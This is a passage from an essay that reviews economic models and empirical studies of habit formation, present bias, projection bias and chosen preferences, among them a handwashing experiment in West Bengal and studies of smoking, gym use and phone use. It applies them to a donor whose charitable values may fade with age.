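where u₁ is satisfaction now, after paying X, u₂ is satisfaction later, and β is the weight on the later period. Spending more raises β. Suppose that a cost of 4 in present satisfaction raises β from 0.80 to 0.85, and that u₂ is 100. The person gains 5 and pays 4, so becoming more patient is worthwhile. If u₂ is only 60, they gain 3 and it isn't. People who expect a good future thus have more reason to become patient, and Becker and Mulligan used this to explain why the rich might be more patient than the poor.

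Strotz had parents training children in patience, whereas here people train themselves. But the calculation counts the gain at the new weight. The current-values standard uses the old weight of 0.80, and by that standard the training is a mistake, because the person gives up 4 and gains nothing, since satisfaction in the second period is still 100. If the new patience leads them to save more, the result is worse, because by the old weight they were already saving the right amount.

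Becker and Mulligan can answer that people discount the future partly because they find it hard to imagine. Someone who spends time with elderly relatives may realise that she will one day need a pension as badly as they do. She would then regard the greater weight she gives her future as a correction, by a standard she already held. This answer doesn't apply to someone who pictures her old age perfectly well and still cares less about it than about the present. For her, spending resources to become patient would be a real change of values.

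### Soap dispensers in West Bengal

Early evidence that people look ahead came mostly from smoking. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. This suggests that smokers cared about their future health, but not necessarily that they were managing their future cravings. Later studies looked for a link between what people consume now and what they will consume when prices change. Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2017), in *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction*, report that two economists applied this method to milk and found that milk appeared addictive, which casts doubt on the method.

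Hussam and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on washing hands with soap before dinner. Marshall had listed cleanliness with music as something that grows with practice. The study covered 2,943 households with young children in 105 villages in West Bengal, India, and ran from August 2015 to March 2017, according to Science News' *Small bribes may help people build healthy handwashing habits*. Nearly every household already owned soap, and 79% of the mothers said without prompting that it removes germs, but only 14% reported using it before eating. When asked why they didn't, 57% of households said they did not have the habit.

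The researchers' model simplifies Becker and Murphy's. Each day's washing adds one unit to a stock, a fixed share of the stock fades by the next day, and a larger stock makes washing more attractive. To measure washing, the researchers gave some households a wall-mounted dispenser with a hidden sensor that recorded the time of every press.

The researchers divided the villages into two sets. Every household got a calendar and a talk about hygiene, and within each village some households, chosen at random, also got a dispenser. In one set of villages, some families with dispensers received nothing further, while others were later monitored. A surveyor visited them every two weeks, reported on their washing and marked the good days on the calendar. In the other set, every family with a dispenser was monitored from the start and also earned a ticket for each evening on which someone used the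 dispenser around dinnertime. Families could exchange the tickets for household goods and children's prizes. After about two months, some of these families began to earn three tickets an evening instead of one.

To test for foresight, the researchers told some families almost two months in advance that monitoring, or the triple tickets, would begin on a certain date, and circled it on the calendar. Other families started on the same date without warning. The researchers chose who got advance notice by drawing lots, and told the households so, because a family might otherwise have taken its selection as a sign that washing mattered more than it had thought.

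The table gives the differences in how often families washed at dinnertime, in percentage points, from the 2017 version of the study.

| | While it lasted | In the month after it ended | Before it began, if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, against dispenser only | +7 to 8 | +10 | +5, rising to +8 in the last three weeks |
| One ticket plus monitoring, against dispenser only | +24 | +23 | not tested |
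| Three tickets, against one | +2 to 5 | +3, not statistically significant | no clear effect |

The tickets had by far the largest effect. Families with tickets washed 62% of the time, compared with 36% for families with only a dispenser, according to the summary of the published results in the American Economic Association's *Making healthy practices habitual* (2022). At first, the families with tickets washed more just after each visit from the surveyor and then less. Over time their washing became steady, as one would expect if habit was replacing the reminders.

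When the tickets stopped, the researchers told families that the sensor was off, although it continued to record. The gap between these families and those with only a dispenser was still 12 points in the second and third months. It eventually disappeared, but the following winter the families that had earned tickets washed nearly twice as much as the others. If the stock could only fade, it would have been even smaller by then. One possible explanation is that respiratory infections peak in winter, which gives people more reason to wash, and a small remaining habit may have been enough to make these families act on it.

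Persistence alone doesn't prove that a habit had formed. Families might have kept washing because they noticed that their children were healthier. Children in households with dispensers did grow taller and heavier than children in households without them, but Hussam and colleagues found that the families whose children benefited most were no more likely to continue. The researchers had also let everyone get used to the dispenser for two weeks before announcing who would receive what.

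The most interesting result for an agent that wants to choose its future tastes is the effect of announcing monitoring in advance. In the last three weeks before monitoring began, families who knew it was coming washed their hands 39% more often than those who did not. A myopic household would have had no reason to start early. *Rational Habit Formation*, the published version (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022), takes this as evidence that people understand how habits form and act on it.

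Announcing the triple tickets had no such effect. Hussam and colleagues explain that families had little to prepare for, because tripling the tickets hardly changed behavior even once it was in force, and left no lasting habit. This is plausible, but it means that this part of the experiment could have supported the theory but not counted against it. Announcing the first ticket in advance would have been a better test, since that ticket had a large effect. The researchers gave it out from the start so that families would learn how the scheme worked and trust the promise of more. The experiment therefore found that families prepared for being watched, but it didn't test whether people would prepare in the same way for a substantial payment.

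Even the result for monitoring has other possible explanations. Some families may have believed that the monitoring had already begun. The researchers think this unlikely, because they repeated the start date at every visit and showed families a video about it. The announcement may also have kept people thinking about handwashing. The researchers reply that the surveyor's visits reminded every household of handwashing, and that even on those days the families expecting monitoring washed more. But the surveyor also reminded those families, and no others, that monitoring would soon begin. Their washing rose sharply after each visit and fell back almost as sharply, which suggests that they were responding at least partly to the reminder.

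The advance washing also had little measurable effect later. During monitoring, the families who had prepared for it washed about 3 points more than those who hadn't expected it, and after it ended, about 2 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The families who prepared may have known that practice would help, but the experiment doesn't show that their head start gave them a stronger habit.

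It also seems unlikely that anyone's values changed. Most of the mothers knew what soap was for, and presumably wanted healthy children before the dispensers arrived. The experiment made it easier for them to act on a concern they already had. This may encourage the donor, who could build up the habit of giving in the same way while she still cares. But we can't tell from the number of times people pressed a soap dispenser whether repetition could also give her something new to care about.

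### What stays fixed

Many people have found Stigler and Becker's central claim hard to accept. Callahan (2001), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an essay that borrows their title, points out that someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now would normally say that his tastes have changed. He objects that Stigler and Becker get rid of such changes by definition, relying on constant tastes that nobody has observed. Tyler Cowen had already disputed the claim in a 1989 paper called *Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?*

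Behind this criticism is the worry that an economist can redescribe any change of taste as a change in some stock, while a deeper set of tastes stays the same. Stigler and Becker do this even for advertising. If an advertisement persuades a woman that a certain coat will bring her prestige, they say that she wants prestige as much as before but now sees the coat as a cheaper way to get it. This may be harmless for coats and music. But if the method works for everything, then no one's ultimate values ever change, and this follows from how the economist has chosen to describe people rather than from anything learned about them.

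Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by its results. An economist who says that tastes have changed can explain any behavior afterwards but predict very little. One who has to find a changed price or a changed stock must make further claims that could turn out to be false, such as how users will respond to a tax. Becker and Murphy defend their theory in a similar way, saying that "more than language is involved". Their theory predicts that if someone expects a stressful time that would make them drink more, they will begin to drink more now. Theories in which an addict's personalities fight for control predict instead that the sober one will try to restrict what the other can do.

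This is a good defence of consumption capital as a way of predicting behavior. The successful predictions support the idea that past behavior leaves a stock and that people partly foresee its effects, but they don't show that the deeper tastes are fixed. A person who knew that their ultimate values were going to change might prepare for the change just as the families in West Bengal prepared for monitoring.

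It matters a great deal for the donor whether anything deeper stays fixed. Suppose, as an economist might, that she has only ever wanted a warm feeling. If $500 worth of plants can give her as much of it as an $8,000 donation, the model implies that she should cultivate a taste for gardening as soon as possible and keep the other $7,500. She should even hurry the loss of her sympathy if that would make the garden more satisfying. At 30 she would reject this conclusion because it leaves out the people her money helps.

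The economist could put those people into the function, so that the donor has always wanted their health. But that leaves no explanation for why she stops giving. The listener gets more from an hour of music as his stock grows, because the appreciation happens in him. A malaria net, however, protects a child equally well however much sympathy the donor feels, so the price of protecting children doesn't rise when her sympathy fades. If she wanted to protect them, and her income and competing wants are unchanged, she should keep buying as many nets as before. If she stops, the simplest explanation is that she no longer wants the same thing.

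A stock still helps to explain how she changes, since her attachment to the clinic may well grow with each visit and fade if she stays away, as S does in Becker and Murphy's equation. But she has to judge the result by W, which is how much her successor's actions are worth by her present values, rather than by how satisfied her successor will be. Four visits a year are then worthwhile if the patients gain enough from her later loyalty, even if she would have been happier in her garden.

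The judgement by W also avoids the need for a single function that covers both women. Later models of chosen preferences go further and do without a fixed deeper utility. Unlike most people, Becker and Murphy's addict discounts the future at a constant rate and never regrets his plan. Someone who gives extra weight to the present may build up a taste that they would rather not have.

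## When expecting to change makes an agent give in early

A smoker who is sure he will still be smoking next year may see little point in refusing a cigarette today. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, worked out when he is right. They kept Becker and Murphy's idea that past consumption accumulates as a stock, but replaced the agent who discounts the future consistently with one who overweights the present and so abandons plans. Some people in their model foresee that they will abandon their plans, and under certain conditions this makes them give in sooner.

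### Present bias and addiction

At date t, a person in the model values present and future satisfactions at

$$U^t = u_t + \beta\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T}\delta^{\tau-t}u_\tau$$

The discount factor δ reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The present bias β is an extra discount on everything after the present period. If β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, this year has a weight of 1, next year 0.45 and the year after 0.405. Today, the two later years matter almost equally. But when next year comes, it will have a weight of 1 and the year after only 0.45, so someone who planned to give up smoking then will want to put it off again. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak first used this formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson later applied it to a single person.

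In each period, the person either uses an addictive product or refrains, and can't commit to doing either later. Each use adds one to the addiction level k, and a share γ of that level survives into the next period. In the simplest version, satisfaction is

$$u_t=\begin{cases} x_t-\rho k_t & \text{if the person uses}\\ -(\rho+\sigma)k_t & \text{if the person refrains}\end{cases}$$

Here x is how strongly the product tempts someone who isn't addicted. The internality cost ρ is the harm that past use causes now, such as a bad cough, whether or not the person uses the product again. The habit cost σ is the extra suffering, such as withdrawal, that an addicted person feels when they refrain.

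A consistent person has β = 1 and carries out their plans. Naive and sophisticated people have the same β below 1 and, as in Strotz's problem, differ only in what they expect to do later. Here the naive person expects to behave like the consistent one from the next period on.

### The first cigarette

To put numbers on O'Donoghue and Rabin's first example, let β be 0.5, δ 0.9, ρ 10 and σ 35. Addiction lasts one period unless the person smokes again (γ = 0), so he is either fully addicted or not addicted at all. A man who has never smoked feels a temptation x₁ to try a cigarette now. From the next period onwards, the temptation will be constant at either 4 or 5.

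If he gets hooked and quits next period, he will lose 10 + 35 = 45 units, once. If he instead smoked for the rest of his life, he would suffer 10 units of harm and get 4 or 5 units of pleasure in every period, a net loss of at least 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 5 in every period is as bad as losing 50 at once, so without present bias he would do better to quit.

The consistent man knows he would quit. A cigarette now would leave him 45 worse off next period, or 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 in today's terms, so he smokes only if x₁ is at least 40.5. The naive man also expects to quit, but he gives everything in the future half as much weight, so he smokes if x₁ is at least 20.25.

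The sophisticated man instead foresees that, if the later pull is 5, he will smoke from next period on whether or not he smokes today. He will then never go through withdrawal, so σ doesn't affect his choice, and the only downside of smoking today is the 10 units of harm it will do next period. In today's terms this is 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, so he smokes if x₁ is at least 4.5. His forecast is correct, because each later self will weigh a pull of 5 against the same harm of 4.5 and smoke.

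If the later pull is 4, which is below 4.5, a later self who isn't hooked will refrain. A later self who is hooked will smoke, because he loses 6 now and a discounted 27 in the future if he carries on, but 45 immediately if he quits. The choice today therefore decides whether he smokes for life. If he smokes a first cigarette, he loses 10 − 4 = 6 in every later period, which is worth 60 next period and 0.45 × 60 = 27 today. He therefore smokes today only if x₁ is at least 27.

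| Smallest first temptation that leads to smoking | Later pull of 4 | Later pull of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Naive | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| Sophisticated | 27 | 4.5 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin explain the bottom row by two effects of foresight. The pessimism effect is that expecting to indulge later makes indulging now seem less harmful, because someone who will never quit need not worry about making quitting harder. The incentive effect is that a person refrains now so that their later self will refrain too. The pessimism effect is always present, but the incentive effect occurs only if the later self's behavior still depends on what happens today.

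Suppose the pull is 5 from the beginning. The sophisticated man starts smoking at once. By his present valuation, a lifetime of smoking is worth 5 − 22.5 = −17.5, while abstaining today and smoking ever after is worth −18. He would rather never smoke, which is worth 0, but he can't make his later selves abstain. The naive man wrongly expects his later selves to have the consistent man's self-control. He refuses the first cigarette to secure a future without smoking, does the same each period, and so never smokes.

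### When addiction is inevitable

Addiction is inevitable for a sophisticated person if

$$x \ge \beta\delta\,\Delta^H$$

where Δ^H is the future harm done by one use to someone who is not yet addicted and expects to use the product for ever after. In the simple version above, it equals ρ/(1 − δγ). This is 10 when addiction lasts a single period, so the pull has to be at least 4.5. If half the addiction survived each period, Δ^H would be about 18 and the pull would have to be at least 8.2. People give up less readily when each lapse has longer-lasting effects.

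When temptations don't change with age, this condition determines whether foresight helps. According to O'Donoghue and Rabin's Proposition 1, if the condition holds, consistent people are the least inclined to use the product, naive people are more inclined, and sophisticated people are the most inclined. If it doesn't hold, sophisticated people fall between the other two.

In Proposition 2, the effect of foresight depends on how addicted people are at the start. Below a certain level of addiction, if naive people would use the product for life, sophisticated people would too. Above that level, if naive people would never use it, neither would sophisticated people. Foresight makes people more likely to become addicted but also more likely to quit. An addict who holds out will gradually have less craving to resist, whereas someone who has never used the product can't become any less addicted.

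The harm from giving up can be large. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.95, which O'Donoghue and Rabin consider plausible for one-year periods, a sophisticated person who starts out unaddicted can lose up to 3.8 times Δ^H. An equally biased person who could commit to a plan at the start would lose at most 0.23 times Δ^H.

But "inevitable" is a little too strong. With a pull of 5, another set of expectations would also prove correct. Suppose the man believes that he will stay off cigarettes as long as he has never had one, and will smoke for life once he has. A first cigarette then leaves him worse off by 5 in every later period, or 22.5 in today's terms, so he refuses it, and his later selves refuse for the same reason. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this outcome because they consider only behavior that would also arise in a long life with a known end. In the last period of such a life, nothing deters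 him from smoking. Restraint in the period before would therefore achieve nothing, so he smokes then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. They acknowledge that the restriction biases the model towards bad behavior by sophisticated people. Real smokers don't know which year will be their last, so a firm belief that one cigarette would end their restraint may be enough to preserve it.

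### Temptations that fade

In a model with constant temptations, a first cigarette appeals as much to a person of 60 as to a person of 20. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt this, and in a second version they let the temptation decline until the person reaches maturity. The inevitability condition then has to hold at maturity, which it can't if a mature person who wasn't addicted would have no wish to start. In that case, sophisticated people are never more inclined than naive ones to use the product, because they know they will be safe if they get through their youth without becoming addicted.

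Fading temptations are worse for the naive. Suppose the first temptation is 25 and the later pull is 4, with the other numbers as before. The sophisticated man refuses, because he would need a temptation of 27 to start. The naive man starts, intending to quit in the next period. When that period comes, quitting at once would mean a loss of 45, while smoking once more and quitting afterwards seems to mean a loss of only 6 + 20.25 = 26.25. He puts off quitting, and faces the same choice in every later period.

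O'Donoghue and Rabin use this version to examine Becker and Murphy's suggestion that events such as a divorce can start an addiction. Suppose a divorce adds 10 units of pain to abstaining for one period, and the product otherwise has no appeal to someone who isn't addicted. With β at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, a consistent person can lose at most 10 units and a sophisticated person at most 20. A naive person can lose 110, nearly all of it from failing to quit after the pain of the divorce has passed. They conclude that self-control problems are a plausible source of severely harmful addiction only in people who are at least partly unaware of them.

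Foresight does less harm in this version because the temptation weakens with age. But the donor expects her temptation to grow, from hardly wanting the bigger house at 30 to wanting it a great deal at 50. Resisting it while young won't bring her to an age when giving is easy, so the paper's reassurance about sophisticated people doesn't apply to her.

### A bottle of wine

Foresight can make a person give in early even without a habit. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) studies activities that a person must do exactly once, such as seeing a film or writing a paper. The person can choose whether to do it now but cannot commit to a later time.

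Suppose a bottle of wine will give its owner 10 units of pleasure if she opens it this year, 15 next year, 24 in the third year and 40 in the fourth, and that she values pleasure in any future year half as much as pleasure now (a β of 0.5). If she is naive, she plans to wait for the 40, which is worth 20 to her now. She waits again in the second year, but in the third she prefers 24 now to 40 later and opens the bottle. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would open it in the third year. In the second year, waiting for that 24 would be worth only 12 to her, so she would open the bottle then for 15. In the first year, waiting for that 15 is worth only 7.5, so she opens it immediately for 10. Because she correctly predicts her later choices, she gets 14 fewer units of pleasure than if she were naive.

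Foresight has the opposite effect when a task is unpleasant. A naive person keeps postponing her tax return because she believes she will do it tomorrow, while a sophisticated person does it sooner because she knows she might put it off again. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a slight present bias can severely harm only naive people when the cost comes first, and only sophisticated people when the reward comes first.

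Foresight helps when a person can act now to affect what her later self does. Finishing the tax return takes the decision away from tomorrow's self, and a smoker who avoids getting hooked makes his later self easier to restrain. The wine's owner has no such influence, because keeping the bottle for another year doesn't make her more patient. Her forecast only lowers her estimate of what waiting is worth.

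### Surrender and steering

The smoker who gives in early has foreseen what he will want and adapted to it, so his surrender is a form of acceptance. He is not steering, because he does nothing to influence what he will want. In the model, he could do so only through his own smoking. O'Donoghue and Rabin also leave out external commitments, such as checking into a clinic.

The absence of these options matters a lot. Suppose the sophisticated man, who faces a pull of 5 both now and later, could take a course that would reduce the later pull to 4. Addiction would no longer be inevitable, and he would refuse the first cigarette, since he would now need a temptation of 27 to accept it. His prospects would improve from −17.5 to 0, so he should be willing to give up as much as 17.5 units of present satisfaction to reduce the later pull by just one unit. The naive man would give up nothing for the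 course, because he already expects to refrain. So the agent with the most reason to give in under the two-option model may also have the most reason to influence how his desires change, and he should look for a third option before concluding that he might as well smoke.

For most of her gifts, the donor would be wrong to reason, like the smoker, that giving at 30 isn't worthwhile if she is going to stop at 50 anyway. The smoker's expectations matter because smoking today is worse for him if he will want to quit later. But a malaria net she buys at 30 protects a child for the same number of years whether or not she buys another at 50.

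Pessimism is justified only for projects that depend on her later self's help. A three-year degree in public health might be worthwhile if she will use it in charitable work for 30 years, but not if she will leave for a better-paid job after five. If the attachment to her clinic would make her stay, it would also make the degree worthwhile. By influencing how her values change, she could keep projects that she would abandon if she only predicted the change accurately.

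Present bias is only partly like changing values. The smoker's selves disagree only about how much extra weight the current moment deserves, and each would prefer that the others didn't smoke. When a constant pull of 5 leads the sophisticated man to smoke for life, every one of his selves is worse off than if none of them smoked. O'Donoghue and Rabin can therefore treat the preference for immediate gratification as an error and measure harm by what the person would want for himself if asked in advance.

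The donor and the woman she will be at 50 have no such common ground. The older woman won't regard her house as a lapse or wish she had tied up more of the money when she was younger. No plan for the money suits both of them, because they disagree about whether each dollar should go to strangers. Asking the donor in advance would just let her younger self decide.

### Projection bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive smoker makes only one mistake. He knows exactly how smoking will change his cravings, and errs only about how much weight he will give to the present when they come. People may also misjudge the cravings themselves, or whatever else they will come to want. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, proposed that people see which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They applied this to changes that people cause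 themselves, such as addiction, and to changes that come with age. In the simplest version of the idea, a person who is in state s today and will be in state s′ later predicts that consuming c will then give them

$$\tilde u(c, s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s') + \alpha\,u(c,s)$$

An α of 0 means people predict their later tastes correctly, and an α of 1 means they expect to feel as they do today.

Some of the clearest evidence that people mispredict their own preferences concerns hunger. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, office workers chose a snack that they would receive late in the afternoon a week later, when they could expect to be hungry. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42% of those who had just had lunch. In another experiment, students predicted that they would sell a mug for $3.73 on average once they owned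 it, but when they had it they asked for $5.40. People have plenty of practice at being hungry and owning things, so inexperience can hardly explain these errors.

The evidence on slower changes is weaker, as Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge. Much of it compares one group's predictions with another group's experience, and people may use a happiness scale differently after their lives have changed. An agent deciding whether to steer changes in its values can learn more from studies that follow people who are about to acquire a habit and test whether they predict it.

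### Gyms, cigarettes and phones

Acland and Levy (2013), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they had never regularly gone to a gym. The researchers offered everyone $25 to go once in the first week, and offered a randomly chosen group another $100 to go twice a week for the next four weeks. Before and after those four weeks, all participants predicted how often they would go in five later weeks. They also put a value on coupons that would pay them between $1 and $7 for each visit in a given week.

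After the payments ended, the people who had received the larger offer went to the gym about a quarter of a visit more per week than the others. Acland and Levy estimate that about a third of them had formed a habit, and that the habit added as much to the appeal of each visit as a $2.60 payment would have. Beforehand, the participants' predictions implied a habit worth less than 25 cents a visit. This corresponds to an α of 0.9, which means they foresaw almost none of the change.

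Someone with such expectations will rarely invest in a new taste. If a habit took $30 worth of effort to form and lasted for 20 visits, it would be worth $52. But a person who expected the habit to be worth only 25 cents a visit would value it at $5 and not bother.

Acland and Levy's estimate of α is imprecise. Its margin of error includes the much lower values, between 0.31 and 0.50, that other economists found in catalogue orders for winter clothing. The habit also largely disappeared over the winter break, so people who expected no lasting change were nearly right about the following year.

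Participants in both groups made a larger mistake about their self-control. Before the four weeks, they predicted between 2.5 and 5.5 times as many visits as they later made. Acland and Levy calculate that people expected to be only about a third as present-biased in the future as they actually were.

*Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation* (Chaloupka, Levy and White, 2019), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, reports that smokers make both mistakes. In a 12-week experiment with 397 American smokers, participants overestimated their chance of abstaining in a later week by nearly 40 percentage points. On average they had a β of 0.67 but expected it to be 0.85. In the second month, the researchers gave some of them extra incentives to abstain, which made abstaining easier in the third. The smokers had not expected this benefit and still didn't recognise it when the incentives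 ended. By then they were more likely to abstain, but had become more pessimistic about doing so. Chaloupka and colleagues point out that projection bias alone can't explain this, since someone who projects their current state should notice the change once it has happened.

These findings also raise doubts about the older evidence that smokers plan ahead. Gary Becker, Michael Grossman and Kevin Murphy found in 1994 that people smoked less when future prices were going to be higher. But a permanent price rise reduced smoking only 1.17 to 1.35 times as much as a temporary one. For a consistent smoker with a discount factor of 0.95, O'Donoghue and Rabin's model predicts a ratio of 20. Taken at face value, the 1994 results imply that smokers discount the future at 56% to 223% a year. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest instead that many smokers always intend to quit soon, and so take little notice of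 what cigarettes will cost in later years. They suggest this only tentatively, because their model of prices is crude.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) best separates what people know from what they do among these studies. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, recorded their screen time with a phone app, and asked them to predict how much they would use web browsers and five apps, including Facebook and YouTube. They told a randomly chosen group, three weeks in advance, that they would receive $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced this use over a three-week period. The advance notice gave people time to start weakening the habit before the payments began.

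While the payments lasted, the group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 39%. The difference was still 19 minutes in the next three weeks and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. People accurately predicted that the effect would last, but they hardly prepared for it. In the weeks before the payments, their use fell by only 12% of the amount that Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for someone who takes the habit fully into account, and it may not have fallen at all.

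The handwashing families in West Bengal started early when they knew monitoring was coming, though reminders may explain part of their response. The phone users had a correct belief about the habit but mostly didn't act on it. To steer how it changes, an agent may therefore need both to forecast the change accurately and to think of the forecast when it decides what to do. People picking up a phone perhaps seldom think of it.

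Participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues were more willing to accept restrictions. Some were allowed to set daily limits that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% of them set limits that constrained their use, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. People in the comparison group underestimated their future use by only about 4%. The participants had volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the coronavirus pandemic, and may have been unusually worried about their phones. Even so, their behavior suggests that people may find it easier to restrict what they can do later than to change what they will want.

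### Do people foresee changes in their values?

Coming to like the gym or a phone less is quite different from ceasing to care about strangers. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) includes a study of values, in which 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated how important ten basic values, such as success, security and pleasure, were to them. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared how 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30.

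At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues found the same pattern for personality and preferences, in studies with more than 19,000 participants in total. They concluded that people think they have finally become who they will remain.

The comparison depends on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study did not measure how much people actually changed, so the same gap would appear if people exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had included two checks on this in the original paper. They asked some participants whether they still had the same best friend as ten years earlier, which few people would get wrong, and found the gap there too. They also compared their personality results with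 a separate survey that tested the same people twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the survey gave 0.52, people's memories 0.51 and their predictions 0.65. People therefore seem to have remembered past change about correctly and predicted too little future change, but this check covered personality, not values.

Later researchers used the same survey to compare individuals' predicted and actual changes, though only in life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 American adults and found that 36% had expected too little change over about nine years, 38% had been accurate and 26% had expected too much. They concluded that the illusion did not describe most people. In their reply, *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) calculated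 from the same survey that people had, on average, changed more than they predicted.

Both calculations are correct. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, repeated the second one and found an average change of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10, against a predicted 0.82. But that average ignores whether each change was a rise or a fall. When they took direction into account, they found that people up to their fifties had expected too much improvement and people in their seventies too much decline. An agent that wants to steer how its values change needs to know the direction as well as the amount, since a person who correctly expects to change by one point may still prepare for a change in the wrong direction.

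Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, come closest to testing the donor's kind of forecast. They asked 155 American students to rate their personality and the importance of ten values, and to predict their ratings a year later. They also followed 203 students through the four months around their graduation. At the end, both groups gave new ratings and tried to recall their old ones. On average, people had changed more than they predicted and more than they remembered. If memory understates change, Jarrett's objection is much weaker.

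Some of the apparent change may be noise, however. People who answer the same question on two occasions will give slightly different answers even if they haven't changed, whereas they give their current rating and their prediction in one sitting. Measured change will then tend to exceed predicted change even among people who forecast perfectly. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires in the second study, and people underestimated their change only on the less reliable one, as one would expect if noise accounts for part of the result.

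Noise is less likely to explain their finding about direction, because random errors should push ratings up about as often as down. The students tended to predict that their values would become more important to them and their personalities would improve, but on most measures about as many people declined as improved. In the one-year study, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted an average rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but dropped by 12. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of almost 8 points and gained 13. The researchers found the same asymmetry for values, where a decline meant rating a value as less important than before.

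The students were about 22 years old, and a year is short compared with the donor's twenty. But their error is the one that would matter most to her. People seem to find it easier to imagine caring about more things, or caring more deeply, than to imagine that something will stop mattering to them. If the donor had relied on introspection at 30 instead of her older colleagues' example, she would probably have foreseen the clinic and the children but not that she would lose her sympathy for strangers.

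## Choosing an outlook, and changing it step by step

An agent that correctly foresees how its values could change still has to decide whether to judge the result by its current values, its later ones, or both. The donor at 30 thinks little of a life spent on comfort, but if she is living that life at 50, she may think it excellent. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models a person who gives some weight to both opinions and chooses, one period at a time, which outlook to have next.

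Becker and Murphy's addict can change his tastes only by consuming or by paying to alter his stock. In this newer model, people adopt an outlook directly and at no cost. This is much easier than anything the donor can do, but it lets us ask which outlook she would choose separately from whether she could acquire it.

### Two opinions of the same future

Bernheim and colleagues call an outlook a worldview. Write α_t for the worldview a person has in period t, x_t for what she does then, and U(α, x) for how good action x is by worldview α. In period t, she values the present and the future together at

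$$V_t = U(\alpha_t,x_t)+\sum_{s>t}\delta^{\,s-t}\big[\lambda\,U(\alpha_t,x_s)+(1-\lambda)\,U(\alpha_s,x_s)\big]$$

Here s stands for each later period, and δ is the discount factor, as it was for the smoker. The bracket contains two valuations of the same future action, one based on the worldview she will have by then, with weight 1−λ, and one based on her present worldview, with weight λ. Her mindset flexibility sets these weights, and a higher λ means she is less flexible. In each period she chooses an action and the next period's worldview, but she can't bind her later selves, who will choose again by the same formula.

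If λ is 1, she judges the whole future by her present values, which is the current-values standard. Liu (2026) proves in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* that if λ is 0, she moves at once to whichever worldview will leave her most satisfied.

Take a lawyer who judges her life by professional success. By this worldview, her long hours at the firm are worth 6 a year, and a quiet life in the country would be worth 2. If she adopted a more contented worldview, she would move to the country and find life there worth 10. Each year after the switch would then be worth

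$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 10+\lambda\cdot 2 = 10-8\lambda$$

Staying as she is gives her 6 by either valuation, so she switches if λ is below 0.5. At λ = 0.7, switching is worth only 4.4, so she stays at the firm, although she knows she would be happier in the country.

This calculation needs a common scale for satisfaction under different worldviews. If we added 4 to every number on the contented worldview's scale, country life would be worth 14 on that scale, and the lawyer would switch at any λ below two thirds, even though the two lives would still rank in the same order on that scale. Liu points out that adding a constant to every worldview's numbers doesn't affect the choice, but adding it to only one worldview's numbers can. The problem disappears when λ is 1, because the new worldview's numbers then get no weight. Anyone who gives the new worldview some weight needs a way to compare one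 worldview's 10 with another's 6, and the model treats that comparison as an input.

### When a worldview lasts

People can also mix worldviews. Let α be the weight the lawyer gives to ambition, with the rest going to contentment. Suppose long hours are worth 4 to a fully contented person.

| | Long hours at the firm | Quiet life in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious worldview | 6 | 2 |
| Contented worldview | 4 | 10 |

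Here the life each worldview prefers is worth more by that worldview's standards than by the other's. In their 2020 online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that such cases have a critical weight (Proposition 1). Anyone above it becomes wholly ambitious in a single step, anyone below it becomes wholly contented, and both stay that way.

With these numbers, the critical weight is (4 + 2λ)/10λ, or 0.7 when λ is 0.8. A lawyer who gives ambition a weight of 0.65 still prefers the firm today, by 5.3 to 4.8. But she converts to contentment, because a future in the country is worth 5.84 a year to her once she counts how much she will enjoy it, while a future as a wholly ambitious lawyer is worth 5.44. Her present choice of job therefore does not reliably predict which worldview she will choose.

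Proposition 2 covers any number of worldviews. Suppose that a worldview has a single best action and that no other worldview values that action as highly. Then its holder will keep that worldview if λ is high enough. In the lawyer's case, pure ambition lasts if λ is above 0.5, as in the first calculation.

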